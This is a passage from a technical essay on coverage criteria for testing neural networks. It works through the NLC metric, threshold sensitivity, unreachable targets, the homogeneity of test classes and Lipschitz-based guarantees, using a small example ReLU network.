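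But variance isn't monotonic, so adding tests can lower the score. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Suppose two tests make a neuron output +10 and −10. The mean is 0 and the variance is (100 + 100) / 2 = 100. Adding two tests with outputs +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 62.5.

The drop can happen even when the new output lies outside the range seen so far. Adding an output x to n earlier ones with mean μ and variance σ² lowers the variance whenever

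(x − μ)² < σ² × (n + 1) / n

If a coverage measure is the variance of a neuron's outputs, a new test can lower it. Suppose two earlier tests gave outputs of +10 and −10, so the variance is 100. Any third output between about −12.2 and 12.2 reduces the variance. A test that drives the neuron to 12, higher than any earlier test, lowers it to 98.7.

Yuan and colleagues knew about this problem and proposed updating the value only when it increases. Under this rule, if the tests with outputs +5 and −5 come last, they have no effect and the result stays at 100. If they come first, they raise the variance from 0 to 25, and the other two tests then raise it to 62.5. The rule therefore restores monotonicity, as long as new tests come last, but it makes the result depend on the order of the tests.

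To measure how much order matters in practice, Kim and colleagues shuffled the test images 20 times for each of three image classifiers and compared the highest and lowest values. On CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten categories, the lowest value was between 0.8% and 4.2% below the highest. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand categories, the gap was between 7.5% and 10.4%. These differences are much smaller than in the four-test example, but they would still hide a small real difference between two test sets. A tester could make the value repeatable by fixing the order in advance, but the choice of order would still be arbitrary.

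Ren and colleagues encountered both problems with language models. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and added 5,000 adversarial versions. Plain NLC fell in all nine combinations of model and attack. The increase-only version rose in seven and fell in two, and they attribute the two decreases to its sensitivity to order.

NLC also has no known maximum for a large network, so a tester can't turn an NLC value into a percentage. If a network's inputs have limits, its outputs do too, so Kim and colleagues are wrong to describe NLC as unbounded for such a network. Yuan and colleagues deliberately set no maximum and advise developers to push the value as high as they can. They suggest that when the variance stops rising, the tests have explored nearly all of the network's behaviour.

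In the example network, the maximum NLC for the hidden layer is 1.36. A neuron's variance is greatest when half of its outputs are at the bottom of its range and half at the top. The inputs (−1, −1) and (2, 2) do this for all three neurons at once, giving outputs of (0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 3). The covariances add up to 12.25, and 12.25 / 9 = 1.36. Yet these two tests reach only two of the seven activation patterns. Adding the table's example input for each of the other five patterns lowers NLC to 0.52, and the increase-only version would leave out all five inputs. A tester who followed the advice to stop when the value no longer rises would stop after two tests.

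Real test sets are unlikely to drive thousands of neurons to their extremes together, so this won't happen so neatly in a large network. Still, variance increases as outputs get farther apart, whereas coverage is supposed to increase as tests fill the space between them.

Another objection concerns how NLC combines its numbers. Kim and colleagues describe two layers of three neurons, each neuron with a variance of 4. In the first layer, the first neuron varies with the second and the second with the third, both with a covariance of 1. In the second layer, only the first and third neurons vary together, with a covariance of 2. The absolute values in the table of covariances, which lists each pair twice, add up to 16 for both layers, so NLC gives them the same score. Kim and colleagues suggest using the table's determinant instead, which measures the volume the outputs spread over. The determinant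 is 56 for the first layer and 48 for the second. They admit that it wouldn't solve the more basic problems. It would also be 0 for any test set with no more tests than the layer has neurons, or if a single neuron in the layer never changed.

Adding up the layers is also a problem, because some layers produce much larger outputs than others. In ResNet50 on ImageNet, the last layer supplied over 89% of the total. NLC was meant to reflect every layer, so Kim and colleagues reject the defence that later layers should count more because they represent more meaningful features. They recommend reporting each layer separately. Two test sets may then be impossible to rank, since each may score higher on a different layer.

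Two of the critics, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had helped to devise surprise coverage, a rival criterion that Yuan and colleagues ranked below NLC. However, the critics' arithmetic is easy to check, and surprise coverage is a fair comparison. Like NLC values, surprise values have no upper limit. Sorting surprise values into buckets gave testers a list of targets, but it required the arbitrary choices that Yuan and colleagues wanted to avoid.

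The critics are right that NLC is not a coverage criterion, since a tester can't use it to say what remains untested. As they acknowledge, it may still be useful for guiding a tool that generates tests. They also leave open whether a continuous measure, perhaps one based on volume, could have the missing properties. For one neuron, the distance between the lowest and highest output would have them. It is 20 for the outputs +10 and −10, stays at 20 when +5 and −5 are added, and needs no threshold. But it ignores gaps inside the range, and dividing the range into sections to find them means choosing settings again.

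### The same tests, different percentages

Those settings can change coverage more than the tests do. Without rescaling, the single test (0.6, 0.6) gives the example network 100% neuron coverage at a threshold of 0, 67% at 0.5 and 0% at 0.7.

The effect is just as large in real networks. Ren and colleagues ran the same 5,000 texts per task through the language model Llama-2 and measured neuron coverage at three thresholds. Average coverage was 96.6% at 0.25, 60.3% at 0.5 and 37.1% at 0.75. At the lowest threshold, further tests could barely raise coverage. Changing the number of sections each neuron's range was divided into made less difference here. Coverage was 98.9% with 10 sections and 87.5% with 100.

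A setting that suits one network may be useless for another. When Yuan and colleagues applied TensorFuzz's distance rule to a classifier of small photographs, a distance of 10 gave a reasonable number of clusters. For the ImageNet version of the classifier, every image formed its own cluster at that distance, so they had to use a distance of 1,000.

Changing k, the number of sections per neuron, can reverse the order of two test sets. Yuan and colleagues compared 17,500 film reviews with an equally large set made by shuffling the words of 100 reviews. They measured how much each set added to the k-multisection coverage that the training data had already reached. With 10 sections, the real reviews added 7.7 percentage points and the shuffled ones added 3.7. With 100 sections, the real reviews added 1.9 points and the shuffled ones added 3.0. Kim and colleagues dispute that the real reviews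 should score higher, but in either case the order shouldn't depend on k.

A coverage percentage means little without its settings, and two percentages are comparable only if they use the same settings. A developer who chooses the threshold after seeing the results can report almost any figure.

### Classes that no input can reach

Some targets are impossible to hit, like the eighth activation pattern of the example network. Testers can't reach 100% coverage unless they identify these targets and remove them from the list.

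Zhu and colleagues explain that, for ordinary programs, whether any input can make a given statement run is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly for every program. Testers can redefine statement coverage to include only reachable statements, but then they may be unable to tell whether they have achieved it.

ReLU networks are easier in principle. Each activation pattern amounts to a list of linear inequalities, such as x1 ≤ 0, x2 ≤ 0 and x1 + x2 > 1 for the impossible pattern. Linear programming, a standard method, can efficiently check whether even a long list has a solution. Sun and colleagues use it to construct test inputs.

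Proving that a target is unreachable can be hard because of the number of patterns involved. A target such as "this neuron in the fifth layer is on" doesn't fix whether any earlier neuron is on or off, so the proof may have to rule out every pattern the earlier neurons could form. Solvers can skip many of these patterns, but not reliably. According to Sun and colleagues, achieving full coverage of activation patterns is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case.

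Sun and colleagues generated tests for ten small digit classifiers and reached between 86.7% and 100% sign-sign coverage. Three of the four networks with five hidden layers stayed below 90%. The remaining pairs of neurons may be impossible to cover, or the search may have failed to find suitable inputs. Sun and colleagues write that their solver finds a pair of inputs whenever one exists, but it starts from the activation pattern of one input at a time, so it would have to try every pattern to show that a pair of neurons can't be covered.

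The proportion of unreachable targets varies widely. Kim and colleagues cite Ammann and Offutt's view that such targets are rare in practice. Zhu and colleagues, however, report that Weyuker found 49% and 56% of the required paths unreachable in two groups of ordinary programs. Weyuker used a demanding criterion that follows each value from where the program sets it to where the program uses it.

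The last few percent of coverage can matter. Zhu and colleagues describe an experiment by Frankl and Weiss on nine small programs, using a less demanding criterion of the same family. The chance of finding an error clearly depended on coverage only when coverage was above about 97%. If the same were true of a network, a tester stuck at 87% would need to know whether the other 13% was reachable.

One way to report coverage accurately is to separate targets proved unreachable from those the tests have not reached. If the tests hit 80 of 100 targets and a solver proves that 5 others are unreachable, 15 remain unresolved. Coverage of the reachable targets is then at least 80 / 95, or 84%, and it is 100% if all 15 are unreachable.

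Even when the solver reaches a target, the input it finds may be noise. A solver can't determine whether a realistic image would also reach the target, because nobody has a formula for "realistic".

### When one criterion includes another

One criterion subsumes another, meaning it is at least as strict, if every test set that fully satisfies the first also fully satisfies the second. Branch coverage subsumes statement coverage, because a test set that takes every branch must also run every statement. In the example network, covering all seven reachable activation patterns guarantees full neuron coverage, since each neuron is on in at least one of them.

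Subsumption only concerns full coverage, so it implies nothing about a test set that reaches 80% on one criterion and 60% on another. For many pairs of criteria, neither subsumes the other, and Kim and colleagues expect this to be true of most criteria for networks. In the example network, neither k-multisection coverage nor DeepCT's coverage of pairs subsumes the other, because the four tests that fully satisfied each criterion fell short on the other.

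Sign-sign coverage normally subsumes neuron coverage, but it may not if unreachable targets are removed. Suppose every sign-sign target for some neuron is impossible because the earlier neurons never change sign one at a time. If the tester removes those targets from the list, no remaining target requires the neuron to switch on, even though some inputs may switch it on.

A stricter criterion also does not always find more failures. Suppose a loose criterion for the example network requires one input that switches on h1, and a strict criterion requires one that switches on h1 and h2 but not h3. Any test that meets the strict criterion also meets the loose one, so the strict criterion subsumes the loose one. The network is wrong on 60% of the area where h1 is on, so a random input that meets the loose criterion has a 60% chance of revealing a failure. A random input that meets the strict criterion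 never reveals one, because the network is right on all such inputs.

Zhu and colleagues report Frankl and Weyuker's general proof that subsumption doesn't guarantee better fault detection. But Zhu later found that the stricter criterion does at least as well if the tester draws random inputs without regard to the criterion and uses it only to decide when to stop. In the example, a tester drawing inputs from the whole square needs 2 on average to satisfy the loose criterion and 32 to satisfy the strict one. The chance of seeing at least one failure in those tests is 68% for the loose criterion and 93% for the strict one. The improvement comes entirely from running more tests, which the tester could have done without any criterion.

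### What safety standards require

In safety-critical industries, testers cannot always choose the level of coverage. Sun and colleagues note that several of the most demanding safety standards use statement coverage and MC/DC as measures. MC/DC makes sense for conventional aircraft software because engineers wrote the software's conditions individually.

Applying the same requirement to a network's code achieves very little. A program for the example network contains one decision, whether s is above 0, with a single condition. The two tests that gave the program full branch coverage therefore also give it full MC/DC, and they reveal no failure.

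Sun and colleagues cite a recommendation that developers verify a machine learning algorithm "with an appropriate level of coverage". As quoted, it doesn't specify a criterion or a percentage, so a developer could meet it with neuron coverage at a low threshold, or spend months trying to cover pairs of neurons that may be impossible to cover.

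## Homogeneity: whether one test can speak for its class

Suppose a safety standard did name a criterion and demand 100% coverage, and a test set reached that level with every output correct. The tester would then have seen the network succeed at least once in every class. How much the tester can infer about the other inputs depends on premise 3, that the network handles all inputs in a class alike.

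A class is homogeneous if the network is right on every input in it or wrong on every input in it. One test is then enough to tell which. Any other class is mixed, and a passing test in a mixed class shows only that the network is right on at least one input in the class.

### Reliability, validity and revealing classes

The idea goes back to 1975, when Goodenough and Gerhart asked what a criterion would need for a passed test to imply a correct program. Call a test set adequate if it satisfies the criterion. As Zhu and colleagues recount, Goodenough and Gerhart required two properties:

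- Reliability: all adequate test sets give the same verdict. If the program passes one of them, it passes every other.
- Validity: if the program has an error, at least one adequate test set reveals it.

If a criterion is both valid and reliable, a program that passes one adequate test set has no errors. Validity means that if the program had an error, some adequate test set would reveal it. Reliability means that every other adequate set would then fail too, including the one the tester ran.

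Howden showed in 1976 that no computable criterion is both reliable and valid for programs in general. The criterion "test every image" is both for a digit classifier, because there are finitely many digit images, but there are too many to test in practice.

Weyuker and Ostrand pointed out in 1980 that, for any given program, every criterion is either reliable or valid, so having only one of these properties shows little. If some adequate test set reveals a failure, the criterion is valid for that program. If none does, all adequate sets pass, so the criterion is reliable. For the example network, the criterion "test only inputs where neither x1 nor x2 is positive" is reliable because the network is right on all of them, but it is useless because it never reveals the failures elsewhere.

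*Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains* (Weyuker and Ostrand, 1980) moves from whole criteria to single classes. Its "revealing subdomain" is what Hamlet and Taylor later called a homogeneous class. A tester can try to justify homogeneity for one class at a time, which makes the requirement more manageable. Bernot, Gaudel and Marre (1991) explicitly treat homogeneity as an assumption, the "uniformity hypothesis", which the tester states along with the test data and the oracle.

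### A perfect partition that is useless for testing

Hamlet and Taylor describe a partition whose classes are always homogeneous. Two inputs belong to the same class if the program gives the same output for both and the specification also requires the same output for both. Hamlet and Taylor prove that a test set with one input from every non-empty class passes if and only if the program is correct.

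The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose every test passes, and take any input x. It belongs to some class, and that class contains a test t.
2. The test passed, so P(t) = S(t).
3. Since x and t are in the same class, P(x) = P(t) and S(x) = S(t). Therefore P(x) = S(x), and the program is right on x. As x could be any input, the program is correct.
4. Conversely, if the program is correct, every test passes.

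The example network has two possible answers and two possible correct labels, which makes four classes:

| | Correct label A | Correct label B |
|---|---|---|
| Network answers A | Area 3.125, such as (0.4, 0.4) | Area 3.75, such as (1, −1) |
| Network answers B | Area 3, such as (1, 1) | Area 6.125, such as (−1, −1) |

Four tests, one per class, are certain to expose the network as faulty, whichever inputs the tester picks.

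Hamlet and Taylor call the partition "perfectly useless for testing". To take one input from every non-empty class, the tester has to know whether the two classes of wrong answers are empty. Finding an input in either of them means finding a failure, which is the purpose of testing. Showing that both are empty means proving the network correct, which makes testing unnecessary. Trying inputs that all land in the classes of right answers doesn't prove that the other two are empty, because the next input might land in one of them.

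Their result shows that guaranteeing homogeneity requires knowing where the program is right, and a criterion based only on neurons doesn't provide that information. The result doesn't rule out homogeneous classes that a tester could find by other means.

### Seven tests that all pass

Activation patterns are the finest of the on/off classes, and all seven in the example network are easy to cover. The table lists a passing test for each pattern and, where one exists, a failing input with the same pattern.

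| Neurons on | Passing test | Score | Failing input | Score | Share of the class that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, −1) | −0.5 | None | – | 0% |
| h1 | (0.8, −0.1) | 0.3 | (1, −1) | 0.5 | 54% |
| h2 | (−0.1, 0.8) | 0.3 | (−1, 1) | 0.5 | 54% |
| h1, h2 | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.3 | None | – | 0% |
| h1, h3 | (1.5, −0.2) | 0.4 | (1.8, −0.1) | −0.1 | 12.5% |
| h2, h3 | (−0.2, 1.5) | 0.4 | (−0.1, 1.8) | −0.1 | 12.5% |
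| h1, h2, h3 | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.3 | (1, 1) | −0.5 | 82% |

The network passes all seven tests, which together cover every activation pattern that can occur, but five of the seven classes contain inputs it gets wrong. In the last class, the network is wrong on most inputs, and the tested input happens to be one it gets right.

In that class, the network answers A for (0.6, 0.6) but B for (1, 1), where all three neurons output 1, so the score is 1 + 1 − 2 − 0.5 = −0.5. The correct label for both inputs is A.

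These seven tests are an unlucky choice. This network is wrong so often that a tester who picked one input at random from each class would see at least one failure about 97% of the time. But finding a failure would still depend on chance, and a second tester with the same 100% coverage might see none. In Goodenough and Gerhart's terms, covering the activation patterns is a valid criterion for this network but not a reliable one.

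### One formula, two answers

Inputs with the same activation pattern share an affine formula (a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant), but the formula gives them different scores. When all three neurons are on, the score is 1.5 − x1 − x2, which is zero on the line x1 + x2 = 1.5. This line runs through the middle of the class, so the network outputs A on one side and B on the other.

Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) show in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* that the same holds for ReLU networks of any depth. Each pattern that occurs has its own linear classifier, which applies inside a convex polytope, a region with flat sides and no dents. The classifier can assign different labels to different parts of its region.

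The shared formula supports one inference about untested inputs. If two inputs in a class get the same label, so does every input on the line segment between them, because the score can't cross zero and come back. The network labels (0.6, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.7) as A, so it labels everything between them as A. The inference doesn't cover (1, 1), which is on the same line but beyond (0.7, 0.7).

A tester can learn much more by recording scores instead of labels. An affine function of two inputs has the form a·x1 + b·x2 + c, with three unknown numbers, so three scores determine it as long as the inputs don't all lie on one line. Take three tests from the class with all neurons on:

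| Input | Score | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.6) | 0.3 | 0.6a + 0.6b + c = 0.3 |
| (1, 0.2) | 0.3 | a + 0.2b + c = 0.3 |
| (0.7, 0.7) | 0.1 | 0.7a + 0.7b + c = 0.1 |

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives a + b = −2, and subtracting the first from the second gives a = b. So a and b are both −1, and c is 1.5. All three tests pass, but the tester can work out from their scores that the network outputs B wherever x1 + x2 is 1.5 or more.

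For an image of 784 pixels, the formula for one score has 785 unknowns, so the tester needs 785 suitable images from the same class. Cong, Chu and colleagues (2019), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs*, use this approach on networks whose weights are secret. They alter an input slightly in many ways, collect the network's predictions and solve for the formula. They use more equations than unknowns, which lets them check that all the altered inputs fell in the same region. Someone who has the weights can compute the formula from them and the activation pattern, without any tests.

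Even the exact formula describes only what the network does. To conclude that the answer B is a mistake when x1 + x2 is at least 1.5, the tester has to know that the correct label there is A. A one-line rule gives the correct labels for the example network. For handwritten digits, the tester could recover all 785 numbers and still have no such rule to compare them with.

### Same state, same output, same correctness

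The state of the neurons, the answer and its correctness can come apart even between inputs with the same activation pattern:

| Two inputs | Hidden neurons | Network's answers | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 1) | Same pattern, different outputs | A and B | Right and wrong |
| (0.8, −0.1) and (0.3, −1) | Same pattern, different outputs | A and B | Both right |
| (0.8, −0.1) and (0.8, −1) | Identical outputs | A and A | Right and wrong |

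The last pair is the biggest problem for white-box criteria. Both inputs make h1 output 0.8 and the other two neurons output 0, so both score 0.3 and get the same label. But the inputs sum to 0.7 and −0.2, so the correct labels are A and B respectively. The network therefore mislabels one of them, and nothing a tool could record about the hidden neurons distinguishes that input from the other.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found the same problem in large image classifiers. They looked for changes to an image that alter its correct label but not the network's response, the opposite of ordinary adversarial examples.

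To find different images with the same scores, Jacobsen and colleagues built a classifier that can run backwards, from its final numbers to the image that produced them. The first 1,000 of those numbers are the scores for the 1,000 labels, and the rest have no effect on the answer. They combined the scores of one photograph with the remaining numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same scores as the first. The network's error rate was 29.5%, close to the 28.7% and 30.4% of two standard classifiers, so the result wasn't due to poor accuracy. A search on ResNet152, an ordinary network that can't run backwards, also produced images with nearly matching scores.

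If TensorFuzz records only the logits, it would put such an image in the same cluster as the photograph whose logits it shares. A criterion that uses earlier layers might separate them, since the invertible network keeps all the information about the image until its last step. The images are artificial, so they don't show how often two natural photographs share logits in this way.

Trying to fix this by making a network more consistent can introduce other errors. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that classifiers trained to ignore small changes were more likely than undefended ones to keep their answer when the correct label had changed. Such training enlarges the groups of inputs that get the same output, and some groups then include inputs with different correct labels.

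### Mixed classes in real networks

Adversarial examples show that classes based on meaning contain both inputs a network gets right and inputs it gets wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported finding such examples for image classifiers with a simple optimisation procedure. The original and altered images look identical to a person, who would put them in the same class, whether that is "snowy night" or "bold digit with few breaks". But the network classifies only the original correctly. Aghababaeyan and colleagues give this as their reason for rejecting the homogeneity assumption for networks.

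The argument doesn't carry over directly to activation patterns, because a change too small to see may still switch neurons on or off. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, checked this with a method that finds every linear region along a straight line between two inputs. They used it to test the explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that adversarial examples arise because networks behave too much like linear functions. On that view, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same linear region.

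They found many regions between the original image and the adversarial one. In one set of normally trained networks, the line towards the adversarial image typically crossed 36% more regions than a line of the same length in a random direction. The formulas in these regions also differed greatly from the formula at the original image. So a typical adversarial example shows that coarse classes are mixed, but it usually has a different activation pattern from the original image and so can't show that the original's pattern is mixed.

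Criteria such as k-multisection coverage lie between these extremes. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) found adversarial examples spread throughout the fine divisions that such criteria draw, while the available natural inputs were very sparse. If adversarial failures turn up almost everywhere, a natural image that passes doesn't show that the rest of its class would pass. A tool that searches for adversarial examples will also find failures whichever classes it visits, so its success is no evidence that visiting more classes helped. Li and colleagues suspect that this explains much of the fault-finding that earlier papers credited to high coverage.

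Homogeneity depends on which inputs the tester allows, so a defender of coverage can fairly argue that most networks have no attacker and that adversarial examples shouldn't count if they never occur in use. If x1 and x2 were always positive in use and their sum was always below 1.5, the example network would make no mistakes and all its remaining classes would be homogeneous. But someone has to establish those limits, and the failures that Pei and colleagues found included a slightly darkened photograph, which a camera could take on an ordinary evening.

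Behaviour can also vary inside a natural-looking class without any attacker. Sotoudeh and Thakur studied a network for ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. In a head-on encounter, they varied only the distance to the other aircraft. The network advised "weak left" over one range of distances, except for a short interval in the middle where it advised "strong left". Evenly spaced test points missed that interval. When the other aircraft was behind and to the left, the network sometimes advised a weak left turn towards it.

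Some evidence favours classes based on activity. In *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, He, Lei and colleagues (2021) classified handwritten digits from activation patterns alone, giving each image the most common label among the images with the most similar patterns. Across five network designs, 98.6% to 99.5% of the digits were labelled correctly. Images with similar activation patterns therefore usually have the same correct label.

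Showing that one test usually represents its class is a weak result for a tester. If a network is right on 99% of its inputs, even classes drawn at random will be about 99% right, and a passing test will represent nearly everything in its class. The classes are useful only if they separate the inputs the network gets wrong from those it gets right, and high average agreement doesn't show that they do.

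### Whether finer classes help

Hamlet and Taylor observe that a class containing both failures and successes can always be called too coarse, since some finer division would have separated them. The tester learns which division only after seeing the failure, as in Cheng and Yan's refinement of believed equivalence.

It helps to have a measure of how mixed the classes are. Li, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, a second paper by the same group, supply one. Give each input the value 1 if the network is right on it and 0 if it is wrong. A standard result in statistics, the law of total variance, splits the variance of these values into two parts:

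total variance = average variance within the classes + variance between the class averages

If every class is homogeneous, the values within each class are equal and the first part is 0. The first part makes up nearly all of the total if the classes are no better than a random division.

For the example network, where every point of the square is equally likely, the total variance is 0.42 × 0.58, or about 0.244. The table shows how much of it remains inside the classes under different divisions.

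| Inputs divided by | Number of classes | Variance left within classes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 2 | 99% |
| Activation pattern | 7 | 61% |
| Activation pattern and network's answer | 13 | 24% |
| Exact outputs of all hidden neurons | Infinitely many | 22% |
| Network's answer and correct label | 4 | 0% |

Finer classes help at first. Splitting each activation pattern by the network's answer divides the class with all neurons on into two homogeneous parts, because A is always the correct answer in that class. Further splitting achieves almost nothing. Even a separate class for every possible state of the hidden neurons leaves 22% of the variance, all of it from pairs like (0.8, −0.1) and (0.8, −1) that produce the same hidden state. Hamlet and Taylor's partition removes all the variance with four classes, because it uses the correct labels.

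So classes can stay much larger than single inputs if their borders follow the borders between right and wrong answers. Those borders depend on where the network's answers change and where the correct answers change. For a ReLU network, the first can in principle be computed from the weights, because the network has finitely many activation patterns and, within each, a flat border between any two labels. The second can come only from a specification or an oracle.

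Whether a class can be homogeneous also depends on how the failures are arranged. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* found that moving an image steadily in an adversarial direction produced continuous stretches of failures, not isolated points. The paper takes this as evidence against wrong answers being finely scattered among right ones, which would make every class of more than negligible size mixed. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* had described the failures as "pockets" that random sampling near an image rarely hits. Both descriptions could be true of regions that are broad in a few directions and thin in most others. Classes could in principle separate such regions from the correct answers, but a tester would need to know those few directions.

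Splitting by activation pattern reduces classes to single inputs long before then. A study by He and colleagues measured how often training images share a pattern, using the ratio (n − m) / n, where n is the number of images and m the number of patterns they occupy. If 10,000 images occupied 9,990 patterns, the ratio would be 0.1%. The measured ratio was almost zero for standard networks trained on digits and on small photographs, so nearly every image was alone in its class.

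When the single hidden layer had very few neurons, however, nearly all the digit images shared their patterns with others, and the ratio fell towards zero as the layer grew wider. Random noise also shared patterns far more than real images did, with a ratio above 80%. He and colleagues suggest that training shrinks the regions around the data and leaves distant regions largely unchanged. If so, the large classes, where one test would have to represent many inputs, are mostly classes of noise.

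Larger classes are less homogeneous, and smaller ones leave most of the input space untested. Li and colleagues see the same conflict. They attribute the value of code coverage to two things: inputs that run the same code are homogeneous, and high coverage requires diverse tests. A network has no branches to group its inputs into homogeneous classes, and any description of its state detailed enough to predict its mistakes has too many possible values for a small test set to represent.

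Researchers avoid the conflict when they group failures after the fact. *CAFD* (2026), a method for detecting faults in image classifiers, follows Aghababaeyan and colleagues in clustering misclassified inputs by their features and counts a fault as detected if a test set contains at least one input from its cluster. One input does stand for many here, but the researchers already know that every input in the cluster fails. They assume that the failures share a cause. *TopoMap* (2025), which divides test inputs into regions by their features, also describes the link between clusters and fault types as an assumption. Clusters of failures leave out the correctly classified inputs, so they don't show whether a new input that resembles a cluster will also fail. Hamlet and Taylor compare fitting partitions to known faults to shooting an arrow and then painting the target around it.

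### Behaviours that the classes leave out

Premise 4 is that the classes include every behaviour that matters. If the classes partition the permitted inputs, no input is missing, so an untested behaviour can exist only in a mixed class. Homogeneous classes would therefore make premise 4 true as well. Overlapping sets don't guarantee this. For example, neuron coverage never requires a test in the quarter of the example network's square where no neuron is on. The network happens to be right there, but neuron coverage would be no lower if it were wrong.

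A behaviour can also be missing because the network never learned the feature it depends on. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that high neuron coverage shows that the tests exercised many of the features learned in training. A test set may achieve this by sharing the training set's biases. Suppose a detector trained only on roads without trams has no neuron that responds to trams. A test set without trams could then activate every neuron, and the coverage report would not reveal the gap.

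In the example network, when x1 is 0.8, the hidden neurons give the same outputs for every x2 from −2 to 0, although the correct label changes at x2 = −0.3. No target defined on these neurons can therefore require a test on each side of that point. A tester who divides the inputs by their meaning can add the distinction if someone knows it matters.

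## Guarantees from full coverage: the added assumptions and their cost

Seven passing tests, one for each activation pattern, proved nothing about the example network's other inputs. Full coverage can prove more only if the tester already knows how fast the network's score can change, how the network behaves throughout each class, or which faults it could have.

### A limit on how fast the score changes

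A function has a Lipschitz constant L if its outputs for any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between those inputs. Distance here means the largest difference in any one coordinate (the maximum norm), so the inputs within a distance r of a given input form a box that extends r in both directions along each axis.

For the example network, L is 3. Its steepest formula is 1.5 − x1 − 2·x2, which applies when only h1 and h3 are on (the formula for h2 and h3 is its mirror image). If neither input changes by more than r, this score changes by at most r + 2r = 3r. No other formula changes faster, so the limit also holds on a path through several classes.

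The margin of a test, m, is the distance between its score and 0. If the network answers A on a test with a score of m, the score at a distance d from the test is at least m − L·d. This is above 0 if d is less than m/L, so the network answers A there too. The same reasoning works for B with the signs reversed. In a network with several labels, the margin is the lead of the highest score over the next highest. Both scores can change by up to L·d, so the answer is guaranteed to stay the same at distances below m/(2L).

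The test (0.6, 0.6) has a score of 0.3, so the label can't change within a distance of 0.3 / 3 = 0.1. The network therefore labels every point A if both its coordinates are between 0.5 and 0.7. The nearest point labelled B is farther away, at 0.15, because the formula that applies around this test has a slope of only 2.

This gives a coverage criterion with a guarantee. If we divide the square into 400 cells with sides of 0.2 and test the centre of each, a margin of at least 0.3 at a centre means that the network gives every input in that cell the same label. For the example network, 312 centres have such a margin and 88 don't, which leaves 22% of the area unsettled. Halving the sides to 0.1 leaves 150 of 1,600 cells unsettled, or 9% of the area. No cell size removes them all, because a cell that the decision boundary crosses contains inputs with both labels.

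The number of cells to cover rises steeply with the number of input dimensions. If each pixel of a 784-pixel image ranges from 0 to 1, cells with sides of 0.2 divide each pixel's range into five, giving 5^784 cells, or about 10^548.

The tester also has to know L. Checking every linear formula is easy when there are seven but infeasible in a large network. It is quicker to multiply limits for the separate layers. In the example network, the hidden layer can at most double a change, because h3 adds both inputs, and the output step can multiply it by up to 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. The product, 8, is a valid limit, but using it reduces the safe distance for (0.6, 0.6) from 0.1 to 0.0375.

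Developers can instead design a network so that L is 1. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) uses such classifiers because their guarantees are easy to compute. These guarantees are lower bounds on robust accuracy, which is the accuracy that remains when an adversary may alter each input slightly. Computing the exact robust accuracy of an arbitrary network is NP-hard.

### Whether the correct label also stays the same

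The Lipschitz argument shows that the network assigns the same label throughout a cell. To conclude that the network is right throughout the cell, the tester must also assume that the correct label is constant there.

In 24 of the example network's 312 settled cells, one test does not decide whether the network is right on every input. For example, the network answers A throughout the cell centred on (1.1, −0.5). This is correct at the centre, where the score is 0.6, but at (1.02, −0.58) the inputs sum to 0.44 and the correct answer is B. One test is enough in the other 288 settled cells, which make up 72% of the square.

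For images, the question is how close two pictures with different correct labels can be. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured this in four collections, using the maximum norm and pixel values from 0 to 1:

| Images | Smallest distance between training images with different labels | Usual limit on adversarial changes |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.737 | 0.1 |
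| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Part of ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.005 |

The last two figures exclude a few duplicates and very noisy images. Two images in a cell with sides of 0.2 are at most 0.2 apart. On these figures, such cells would never contain images with different labels for the digits or, by a small margin, for CIFAR-10, but they could in the other two collections.

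Yang and colleagues also prove that if images with different labels are always at least 2r apart, some classifier labels every image correctly, even after any change of up to r. Their classifier gives an image the label of the nearest class, so a developer would have to know every possible image of every class to build it. The proof therefore shows that such a classifier exists, but not how to train one. In their experiments, the training methods that produced the smoothest networks also left large gaps between accuracy on training images and accuracy on new ones.

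They measured samples and acknowledge that closer pairs may exist among images they didn't have. Covering the whole input space is also difficult because a computer can fade a picture of a 3 into a picture of an 8 in tiny steps, and somewhere along the way people will change their answer or be unable to give one. The separation between labels helps only if the tester excludes these intermediate images from the permitted inputs.

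### Searching a grid around one image

Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, apply the Lipschitz argument to images close to a single original. They consider a grid of altered images in which each pixel value differs from the original by a whole number of steps of size τ. They prove that, under a certain condition, if no grid image within a distance d of the original is adversarial, no other image within that distance is either.

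The condition is that τ is at most 2ℓ/L, where ℓ is the smallest change in the network's confidence that can accompany a change of label. If pixel values can vary continuously, ℓ is 0, because images on opposite sides of the decision boundary can be arbitrarily close together, and the grid would need steps of size 0. This is the same problem as the unsettled cells. Using the margin of each grid image instead of ℓ would at least settle the images away from the boundary.

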